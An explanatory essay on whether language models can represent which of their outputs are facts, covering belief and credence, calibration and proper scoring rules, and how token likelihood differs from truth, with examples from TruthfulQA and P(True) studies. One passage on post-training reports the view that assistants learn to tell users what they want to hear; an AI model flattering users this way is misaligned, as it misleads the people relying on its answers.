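# Calibration, belief and truth: can a language model represent which of its outputs are facts?

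## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people often ask them factual questions. Many of the answers are true and some are false, and the false ones often read just like the true ones. Engineers would like to know whether anything in the program differs between the two cases, because they could then attach a warning to the doubtful answers. Philosophers who work on epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief, have long asked what it is to take something to be true. It is unclear whether a system that assigns probabilities can do this, and whether people do much more than assign probabilities themselves.

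A well-known argument that a language model cannot represent which of its outputs are facts starts from what the model computes. Shanahan (2024), in *Talking about Large Language Models*, considers three prompts. "The first person to walk on the Moon was" gets the reply "Neil Armstrong", a line about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring gets "the Shire", and "Twinkle, twinkle" gets "little star". A human reader recognises a historical fact, a fact inside a novel and a line from a nursery rhyme, but the model performs the same operation each time, finding words that are likely to come next given the statistics of a huge body of human writing. Shanahan concludes that the model "has no notion of truth or falsehood". He calls it a category mistake to confuse knowing that the word "Burundi" tends to follow the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing where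 Burundi is.

The way developers train these programs strengthens the argument. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false, only examples of fluent language. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, makes the point mathematically. The quantity that training minimises has no term that refers to the world, so a high probability means a passage is typical of the language, whether or not it is correct.

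The full objection goes as follows. The program outputs only probabilities of continuations, and its training rewards only agreement with text. That text mixes history, fiction and honest mistakes without labeling which is which. So the probabilities reflect what people tend to write, and nothing in the program distinguishes the continuations that are facts. The premises are about output, training and text, but the conclusion also covers everything inside the program, and most of the disagreement is about that extension.

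### Propositions, belief and credence

Suppose that on a Sunday morning Anna thinks the pharmacy on the corner is open. What she thinks is a proposition, which is something a sentence can express and which is true or false regardless of the wording. "The pharmacy on the corner is open", a German translation of it, and "It was open yesterday", said on Monday, can all express the same proposition. It is true if the pharmacy is open that Sunday morning. Anna's state of mind and the number of people who have written similar sentences make no difference to whether it is true.

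If Anna simply takes it that the pharmacy is open, puts on a coat and goes, she believes outright that it is open. She also has some degree of confidence that it is open, which philosophers call a credence and usually express as a number from 0 to 1. With a credence of 0.95 it makes sense to walk over, but with 0.6 it may be better to phone first. A neighbour who saw the lights on ten minutes ago may share Anna's outright belief but have a higher credence than Anna.

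How a sentence was produced is a separate matter from whether it is true. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, gives the example of a report that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. The report might come from a calibrated instrument, with logs and checks that would expose an error, or from a program that wrote it because numbers like that suit a laboratory report. In both cases, the sentence is true if the sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. But the route from the sample to the sentence differs, and so does the chance that a mistake would be discovered.

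Some critics doubt that a language model can represent or express propositions at all. Reynolds retells a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps an underwater cable between two stranded people and learns to predict their messages without seeing either island. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus's replies would have no connection with what the people are talking about. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes a similar argument that if models have any beliefs, these are about which fragments of text go together. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces one reply to the philosopher Saul Kripke: words refer through the history of their use. People can refer to things they know little about or are wrong about because they picked up the names from others, and a model's words may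 inherit their reference in much the same way. Even if that reply works, it shows only that the model's sentences are about Burundi, and leaves open whether anything in the program differs when a sentence is false.

### What a language model computes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. For example, after "New Orleans is in" (a phrase from Herrmann and Levinstein's 2024 paper *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*), a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To produce text, the software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the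 end and runs the model again.

The probability of a whole sentence follows by multiplication:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A language model's probability for a sequence of tokens is the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the question of who directed *Fight Club*. If the model gives "David" a probability of 0.8 and then gives "Fincher" 0.95, the answer "David Fincher" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Although this looks like a credence, the product shrinks as the text gets longer. Fifty words at 0.8 each come to about 0.000014, which nobody would read as the confidence that a fifty-word statement is true. Keeling and Street trace the difficulty to the fact that the model's probabilities attach to tokens, while credences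 attach to propositions.

An assistant can also write "I am 90% sure". *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats this kind of number as a separate channel because it is generated text. The number may differ from the probabilities the software used to sample the answer.

Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the model on a very large collection of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The penalty at each position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true, so if a passage says that the capital of Australia is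 Sydney, the adjustment makes "Sydney" more likely in that place. This stage produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

Developers turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on sample conversations and then, often by reinforcement learning, to give answers that people rate highly. Millière and Buckner describe the aim as helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein say the models get better at telling users what they want to hear. Both can be right, since raters presumably prefer a true answer when they can recognise one. The premise that training rewards only agreement with text holds for base models but needs qualifying for assistants. Millière and Buckner report an argument that post-training can give a model's internal states the function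 of representing the world, because it selects those states partly for their contribution to factually accurate answers.

### Three questions in one

The question whether a model can represent which of its outputs are facts has at least three readings:

1. Information: can someone compute a score from the model that varies with truth?
2. Belief: does the model itself have a state that works as taking a proposition to be true?
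3. Infallibility: does the model have a marker of truth that is never wrong?

The information question is the easiest to answer yes to. It requires only that the score tend to be higher for true statements than for false ones. The score might be a probability, a measure of how often the model repeats an answer, or something a researcher reads from the network's internal activity. Shanahan allows that a model can contain knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, though nobody thinks Wikipedia itself knows where Burundi is.

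*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses a story to show that someone can be a source of accurate information without believing it. A forecaster has an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market, and gets accurate predictions by reversing his. These predictions depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them and still invests according to his own. Similarly, a researcher who extracts accurate verdicts from a network may be getting information that the network doesn't believe.

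Belief requires the system to use the information. Herrmann and Levinstein look for a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and whose tag helps determine the model's output. Anna's belief plays this kind of role, because it sends her to the corner. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: a pattern of activity represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses the pattern for its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. Interpretationists use a different test. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a definition on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Someone who accepts this definition can attribute beliefs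 to a model without finding any tag inside it.

Nobody can infallibly tell which of their beliefs are true. Suppose the pharmacist fell ill and the pharmacy is shut. Anna's belief is then false, but until she sees the locked door, it seems to her just as it would if it were true. A person who tried to list which of their beliefs are facts would list all of them, including the false ones. Under Harding's condition about misrepresentation, a state that could not be wrong would not even count as a representation. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with a state in a frog's brain that flies, and occasionally bees, trigger. If we declared that the state means "fly or bee", it would never be mistaken, but only because whatever triggered it would count as correct. If the objection asks for an infallible marker, it is sound, but it applies to every fallible thinker, so the real dispute is about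 information and belief.

In both cases, the step from how the model is trained to the conclusion can be challenged. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model only predicts tokens because pretraining minimises prediction error. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the model to an investor who cares only about profit. It would be odd to conclude that the investor has no beliefs about companies, since making a profit depends on them. Similarly, keeping track of what is true might be a good way to predict text. Natural selection favours reproduction, but it has still produced animals that get many things right.

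The investor comparison is weaker than it looks because investors earn money according to how companies actually perform, whereas pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts what people wrote. When writers are reliable, both reward tracking the truth. When the text repeats a common mistake or comes from a novel, a model scores better by predicting the writer's words, even if they are false. A network could do this by representing both the facts and the ways in which writers depart from them, or by representing only what people commonly say. Levinstein and Herrmann claim only that truth-tracking is a real possibility, and that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

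Shanahan has another reason for doubt, which does not depend on the training objective. On this view, belief requires the ability to check claims against the world. Anna stops believing that the pharmacy is open when she reaches its locked door, but a bare model only maps text to probabilities and cannot make such a check. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), a later note by Shanahan, rejects the reading that such systems can never have beliefs and explains that the point is about how to use the word "belief" properly. The word becomes more fitting as developers add cameras, web search, the ability to run code, or a robot body. So whether it is right to speak of belief may depend on whether we mean the network or the assistant that contains it.

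### Do people have more than graded confidence?

The objection that a model has only probabilities also assumes, usually without saying so, that people have something more. Anna sets out for the pharmacy with a credence of 0.95 that it is open, and "believing that it is open" may just be a short description of a credence that high. If so, a model with a suitable credence in the proposition, if it can have one, would have everything belief requires. But taking something to be true may instead be a different state from being very confident of it, one that lets Anna stop weighing the chances and plan the rest of the morning. In that case, a model could be perfectly calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% are true, and still believe nothing.

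Smolin and Wilder point out that people's beliefs are fuzzy, change with how one asks about them, and break the rules of probability. Critics often cite the same faults in language models. Anyone who denies on these grounds that a model has beliefs needs to explain why the faults don't count equally against Anna having beliefs.

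## What calibration measures and what it leaves out

Suppose Anna's credence that the pharmacy was open was 0.95, and it turns out to be shut. This doesn't show that 0.95 was a bad number, because someone who gives 0.95 to many propositions should expect about one in twenty to be false. Finding the pharmacy open wouldn't have shown that 0.95 was a good number either. A single outcome can refute only a credence of 0 or 1, so we need many credences and their outcomes to check anything in between.

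*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) explains the usual check with a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain for each following day. The forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% forecast, and the same agreement holds for every other probability the forecaster uses. Pundits can be very poorly calibrated. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's figures on ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a probability of 65% to rosy scenarios, of which 15% came about, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones, of which 12% came about.

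The same check works for a language model, with questions in place of days and correct answers in place of rain.

### Two ways to score confidence

Researchers rarely have enough answers with exactly the same confidence to compare frequencies, so they sort answers into bins, such as everything from 0.8 to 0.9. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of the bins:

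ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, and the two quantities between the bars are averages within the bin. Suppose a model gives 200 answers with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 80% are correct, and 100 answers with an average confidence of 0.6, of which 60% are correct. The ECE is 2/3 × 0.15 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.10.

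The ECE doesn't show whether a model is too sure or not sure enough. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also subtracts accuracy from confidence. The eleven models tested, from 2024 and 2025, reported an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The ECE can also miss calibration errors that cancel out within a bin. If a model is right 95% of the time at 82% confidence and 75% of the time at 88% confidence, with equally many answers at each, the bin from 80% to 90% looks perfectly calibrated because its average confidence and accuracy are both 85%.

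The Brier score avoids bins by scoring every forecast separately:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σₜ (pₜ − yₜ)²

Here pₜ is the forecast probability that the statement is true, and yₜ is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Brier proposed this score for the U.S. Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version also adds the squared error for the opposite outcome, such as "no rain", which doubles the score. Under some scoring schemes of the time, weather forecasters could improve their marks by forecasting something other than what they expected, and Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to.

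### Proper scoring rules

A penalty can easily encourage exaggeration. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the reported number and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), and a forecaster has a credence of 0.8 in some statement. The expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 for reporting 0.8 but only 0.2 for reporting 1, so the forecaster does better by claiming to be certain.

A scoring rule is proper if this kind of misreporting never pays. In the definition that Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, use, the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the probability distribution from which the outcome comes. Log loss, the penalty that pretraining applies to each token, has this property. If q is the reported probability, the penalty is −ln q when the statement is true and −ln(1 − q) when it is false. If the probability of truth is p, the expected penalty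 is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression as q varies is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q). It is negative when q is below p, zero when q equals p and positive when q is above p, so the lowest point is at q = p. When p is 0.8, the expected loss is 0.50 for reporting 0.8, 0.59 for reporting 0.6 and 0.93 for reporting 0.99. Overstatement raises the loss so much because −ln(1 − q) grows without limit as q approaches 1. The Brier score is also proper, and reporting q instead of p raises its expected value by exactly (p − q)².

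When a statement concerns a settled fact, the meaning of p is less obvious. Canberra is the capital of Australia, and no chance process remains that could give this a probability of 0.8. One answer is that p is the forecaster's own credence, in which case a proper rule gives the forecaster the best expected score, judged by that credence, for reporting it honestly. For a program fitted to many examples, p can instead be the frequency of truth among statements the program cannot tell apart. Dawid similarly treats a rain forecast as an estimate of whether it will rain, which doesn't require a "true" probability of rain on a given day.

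### Calibration without discrimination

Suppose two forecasters assign probabilities to the same 100 statements, half of which are true. Forecaster A gives every statement 0.5. Forecaster B gives 0.9 to 50 statements, of which 45 are true, and 0.1 to the other 50, of which 5 are true. Both are perfectly calibrated, because the share of true statements at each probability equals that probability. But A's Brier score is 0.25 and B's is 0.09.

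The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out in 1973 where such differences come from. In the form that Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (fₖ − pₖ)²

Resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (fₖ − b)²

Uncertainty = b × (1 − b)

The nₖ statements that receive the same forecast pₖ form a group, fₖ is the share of that group that is true, and b is the share of all statements that are true. Reliability is the average squared gap between pₖ and fₖ. Despite its name, a lower reliability is better, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a reliability of 0. Resolution is larger when the groups' shares fₖ are further from b. Uncertainty depends only on the statements and is greatest when half of them are true.

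For B, reliability is 0, resolution is (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16 and uncertainty is 0.25, which gives 0 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.09. A has only one group, whose share of truths is the overall share, so its resolution is 0 and its score is 0.25.

A third forecaster, C, sorts the statements exactly as B does but gives 0.6 where B gives 0.9 and 0.4 where B gives 0.1.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
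|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The last column measures discrimination using the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. A's scores always tie, which gives 0.5. With B, the true statement scores higher in 81% of pairs and ties in 18%, which gives 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9. C has the same AUROC as B because only the order of the scores matters.

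An engineer who wanted to attach warnings to doubtful statements could not use A's forecasts, since any threshold would flag all the statements or none. C's forecasts would work well, despite an ECE of 0.3. They are also easy to correct, because past results show that statements given 0.6 are true 90% of the time. Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, prove that a forecaster can make the correction as results come in, by replacing each forecast with the frequency observed so far when that same forecast was given. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by the whole of the calibration error. They conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

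Some real forecasters are like C. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained half the time when the forecast was 80% or more, and 7% of the time when it was below 20%. The forecasters were much too confident of rain, but they could tell wetter periods from drier ones. Brier also noted that forecasters who can't do this get their best possible score by giving the overall frequency every time, as A does.

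*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that any proper score splits into similar parts, so these results don't depend on squaring the errors. Resolution and AUROC are therefore the measures of whether something computed from a language model varies with truth, which a low ECE does not show.

### Which questions, and which part of them

Calibration is a property of a forecaster and a set of questions together. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, stress that its definition depends on the distribution from which the questions come. Suppose a quiz writer makes a test harder by removing 40 of the 45 true statements to which B gave 0.9. B's credences haven't changed, but only five of the ten remaining statements at 0.9 are true, so B now looks badly overconfident.

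Michael and colleagues found differences of this kind between real question sets. Their models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right on average. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well, all but one small model were underconfident. Calling a model calibrated therefore means little without naming the questions it was tested on, and its users may ask a different mix.

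A model can also be well calibrated on a whole set of statements but badly calibrated on parts of it. Suppose B's fifty statements at 0.9 are 25 about chemistry, all true, and 25 about local history, of which 20 are true. Overall, 90% are true, but someone who asks only about local history should read B's 0.9 as 0.8. Foster and Vohra give an example in which checking the obvious subgroups doesn't reveal the problem. Two wet days alternate with two dry days, and the forecast is always a 50% chance of rain. The forecast is calibrated over all days, over odd-numbered days and over even-numbered days, even though it always rains after two dry days.

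The more subgroups a forecaster must be calibrated on, the more it must discriminate between true and false statements. A is calibrated on the 100 statements as a whole, but not on the fifty to which B gives 0.9, since 90% of those are true. To be calibrated on every subgroup that a piece of information identifies, a forecaster has to use that information. If single statements count as subgroups, a forecaster is calibrated on all of them only if it gives 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood.

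### Expecting to be calibrated

Nobody can run all these checks in advance, so it would be useful if some feature of the forecaster guaranteed calibration. One candidate is coherence, meaning that the forecaster's credences obey the rules of probability. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast must assign probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. This is because, under the forecaster's own credences, the difference between a day's outcome and its forecast has an expected value of zero whatever happened earlier, and such differences average out over a long series. The same result holds for any infinite selection of days, provided that the choice of each day doesn't depend on its outcome.

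Dawid thought this theorem counted against coherence. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and a sensible person would leave that possibility open, but a coherent forecaster gives it a probability of zero. Suppose that every day a forecaster names a temperature that they think the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding, and that after many days the maximum has exceeded it 80% of the time. The obvious remedy is to name higher temperatures. But a coherent forecaster has treated each day as an independent toss of a fair coin, so even this record gives them no reason to change the next forecast. Dawid concluded that a person should drop or correct their credences after such a record, even though this is incoherent.

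The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, accepted the theorem but was not worried by it. Coherence requires only that credences fit together. Someone who is certain of rain on every odd-numbered day and of none on even-numbered days is coherent, even though their forecasts will soon be wrong. Kadane also pointed out that Dawid's forecaster must have settled in advance how to respond to every possible observation, including meteorological discoveries that nobody has made yet. No person can do this, but someone who had might reasonably expect to learn eventually everything there is to learn about tomorrow's rain. Also, no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a claim about an infinite series.

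*The calibration question* (1984) challenges the standard itself, arguing that a long-run frequency is irrelevant to the probability of any particular event. It proposes a definition that applies to a person's entire body of opinion, under which every coherent person is well calibrated. This removes the conflict, but "calibrated" then no longer describes a track record, which is what someone relying on forecasts wants to know about. Kadane's first point seems the most useful here. A coherent forecaster's expectation of being calibrated follows from consistency alone, so it isn't evidence that the forecasts agree with the facts.

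Dawid left open whether some coherent set of credences could be calibrated no matter how the weather behaved. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can be. For any coherent forecaster, there is a possible pattern of weather that departs from every forecast, with rain on, say, 80% of the days with a 30% forecast.

### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can get the guarantee that coherence doesn't provide by choosing forecasts partly at random. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against Nature. A forecaster who doesn't randomise loses, for instance when it rains exactly on the days with a forecast below 50%. Randomising lets the forecaster bring the forecasts and the frequencies as close together as desired on any sequence of weather, provided the weather can't depend on that day's random draw.

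Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, describe a simple method. The forecaster uses only round numbers such as 0%, 10% and 20%. For each number, the forecaster tracks an error, which is how many of the days given that forecast were rainy, minus how many should have been. If any number has an error of exactly zero, the forecaster uses that one. Otherwise, suppose the forecaster has used 40% on ten days and six were rainy, which is two too many, and has used 50% on ten days and four were rainy, which is one too few. The forecaster then chooses between these neighbouring numbers at random, with probabilities of 1/3 for 40% and 2/3 for 50%, which balance the two errors. If it rains, either the error at 40% grows or the error at 50% shrinks, depending on which was chosen. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. In both cases the expected effects nearly cancel. The errors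 therefore grow much more slowly than the number of days, and the average error shrinks to a small value that depends on how finely the numbers are spaced.

Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the forecaster only offsets errors in past forecasts and predicts nothing about tomorrow. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, proves that N³ days are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/N, so a thousand days suffice for an error of at most 0.1.

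Stricter tests of the same general kind don't help. Foster and Vohra report a theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni about tests that give a verdict after a finite number of days. If a forecaster who knows the real probabilities is very likely to pass such a test, then someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can also be very likely to pass it. Setting a fixed pass mark on the Brier score doesn't solve the problem either. If rain is like the toss of a fair coin, even someone who knows this scores about 0.25 and would fail a stricter mark. Comparing two forecasters on the same days does work, because on average nobody scores better than the one who knows the probabilities.

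Such a trick requires learning the outcome after every forecast, so a language model with fixed parameters cannot use it when answering a list of separate questions, because it learns no outcomes along the way. But a calibrated model could still be in A's position, having learned how often statements of a certain kind are true without being able to tell which ones are. The theorem shows that calibration does not imply knowledge, so evidence of knowledge has to come from resolution.

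### What calibration establishes about a single claim

Suppose forecaster B gives a probability of 0.9 to the statement that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If B is calibrated, 90% of the statements B gives 0.9 are true. A reader who sees no relevant difference between this statement and the others then has good reason to adopt 0.9 as their own credence.

The reader can also act on the number without knowing how B arrived at it. Foster and Hart imagine a traveller who lands in an unfamiliar city and hears the local rain forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, a cautious traveller can take an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%, and a hardy one only when it is above 99%, and neither needs to study the city's past forecasts. *Proper Calibeating* proves this in general. Whatever a person stands to gain or lose, as long as the amounts are bounded, someone who takes calibrated forecasts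 at face value could not have done better in the long run by responding to any forecast value with a different fixed action.

But A is also calibrated, and A gives the statement about Burundi 0.5. A reader who has to treat all of A's 0.5s alike also does best by taking them at face value. Calibration gives no reason to prefer either forecaster's number, because each number is the share of true statements in the group where that forecaster put the statement. A reader who knows something that divides the group, for instance that B does worse on local history, should move away from B's number. The complaint in *The calibration question* about long-run frequencies has some force here, since B gives the same 0.9 to 45 true statements and five false ones.

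## From the probability of a sentence to the probability that it is true

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, not propositions, so any estimate of how probable it is that Canberra is the capital of Australia has to come from probabilities of text. The simplest method is to multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The result, the sentence's likelihood, is a poor guide to truth, but there are better ways to use the model's probabilities.

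### Why likely sentences and true sentences differ

A proposition can be worded in many ways, and a language model divides probability among the wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. When the options for the most populous nation in North America are "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 gives "USA" the higher probability. If "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", GPT-3 gives "Canada" the higher probability, because people rarely write "U.S. of A."

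Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". A rare wording is improbable in both places, so the division largely cancels out its rarity. With this correction, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 33% to 58% on one set of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA, but fell from 58% to 54% on another, HellaSwag. Competition between wordings does not explain every wrong choice. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that it cannot change which option ranks first if the strings outside the listed options have less probability than the gap between the top two. If the top two have 0.6 and 0.3, the remaining 0.1 could raise the second only to 0.4.

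Grouping answers by meaning and adding up their probabilities deals with the wordings, but not with how often people say a thing at all. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, separate these influences for grammar. They write the probability of a sentence s as

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here m is the message a writer wants to convey, g indicates whether the writer expresses it grammatically, and the sum runs over all combinations of the two. "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store" because its message is more common. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", since people mostly write about one moon. No single probability threshold separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, so Hu and colleagues compare pairs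 of sentences that have nearly the same message and differ by one error.

Comparisons between true and false sentences can't be controlled in quite the same way. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" match in length and grammar, but they must differ in message because one is true and the other false. Comparing their likelihoods therefore also compares how often people express each message.

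Likelihoods can also break rules that probabilities of truth must obey. All dogs are mammals, so "A golden retriever is a mammal" is at least as likely to be true as "A golden retriever is a dog". But a language model divides probability among the possible continuations of "A golden retriever is a", so giving more to "dog" leaves less for "mammal" and the other continuations. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested pairs like this on base models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, after rescaling the probabilities to allow for the number of plausible continuations. The smallest model in Google's Gemma-3 family gave the broader claim the higher rescaled probability in 65% of pairs, and the largest in 30%. Perhaps larger models are better at predicting which word people would choose, which in this example is "dog".

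The same models did badly on negation. "Dog" should be an acceptable continuation of exactly one of "A golden retriever is a" and "A golden retriever is not a". The probabilities fit this condition better than coin flips would in only 16% to 23% of examples, depending on the model. Next-token probabilities, even rescaled ones, therefore can't simply be used as probabilities of truth, although this result doesn't mean that the models would give a user contradictory answers.

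### What training on text rewards

Suppose a training corpus contains 1,000 passages in which "The capital of Australia is" comes before the name of a city. The counts are invented:

| Source | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference works | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Forum posts | 110 | 690 | 800 |
| All passages | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Log loss, the penalty used in pretraining, is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people wrote each continuation. Given only these five words, a model gets its lowest average penalty, 0.61, by assigning 0.7 to "Sydney" and 0.3 to "Canberra". A model that assigned 0.99 to "Canberra" would be right about Australia's capital, but its average penalty would be 3.23.

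A model usually also has the preceding text as input. If that text looks like an encyclopedia entry, the best probability for "Canberra" is 190/200 = 0.95, and if it looks like a forum post, it is 110/800 = 0.14. To predict this corpus well, a model therefore has to distinguish contexts where writers tend to be right from contexts where they tend to be wrong. That distinction is useful for getting a probability of truth out of the model.

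In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) looked for errors like "Sydney" in real models. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely given the model's training text, and they wrote 817 questions to provoke such answers. One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. Lin and colleagues also compared the likelihoods the models gave to prepared true and false answers, and here no model did significantly better than guessing.

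The test's design caused some of this. While writing the first 437 questions, Lin and colleagues threw out those that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right, which counted against that model. They also scored "No comment" and irrelevant truths as truthful, which helped small models that said little of substance. When only answers that were both true and informative counted, the best model scored 21% and the person 87%.

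The trend with size has not lasted. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 update to the benchmark, reports that larger base models now seem to do better, though base models still score well below post-trained models of similar general ability. Training on text that contains misconceptions evidently doesn't necessarily make larger models repeat more of them. The update also reports that the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance.

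Confidence in the test itself has also declined. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The creators then released a version with one true and one false answer per question. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found that six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and number of negations, still identify true answers with 68.9% accuracy. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A score computed from a model could therefore appear to track truth on such a test when it is only responding to the style of the answers.

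"Sydney" is a particularly awkward error because so many people make it. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared shared and scattered errors, and found that small models on the whole favoured the truth only over errors they couldn't predict. The models were trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59%, and the smaller ones showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one false rule for each type of problem, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, and the shortfall from 50% came mostly from differences in length.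 The models did favour the truth over a false rule of another kind, which Krestnikov can't fully explain.

Krestnikov also shows that comparing answers head-to-head, a common method, exaggerates such preferences. Suppose half of the texts give the right answer and the other half are spread evenly over ten wrong ones. A model that copies these frequencies assigns the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05. The right answer is then ten times as probable as any single wrong one, although right and wrong answers have the same total probability. In Krestnikov's experiment, the 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution in 87% of head-to-head comparisons, which greatly overstates the preference indicated by its 59% share.

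### Asking for the label "True"

One can ask the model whether a claim is true instead of measuring the probability it assigns to the claim's words. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Their prompt contains a question, a proposed answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". They call the probability that the model continues with "(A)" P(True). Because this is the probability of the label rather than of the claim, the claim's length and the rarity of its words no longer affect it directly.

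Kadavath and colleagues started with multiple-choice questions before using this format. Their large models were well calibrated when they saw all the options and answered with a letter. The researchers would not have expected calibration without visible options, because equivalent answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability. But a model can choose among options just by comparing them. When "none of the above" replaced one of the options, accuracy fell and calibration deteriorated, which suggests that the models were much worse at judging each option separately.

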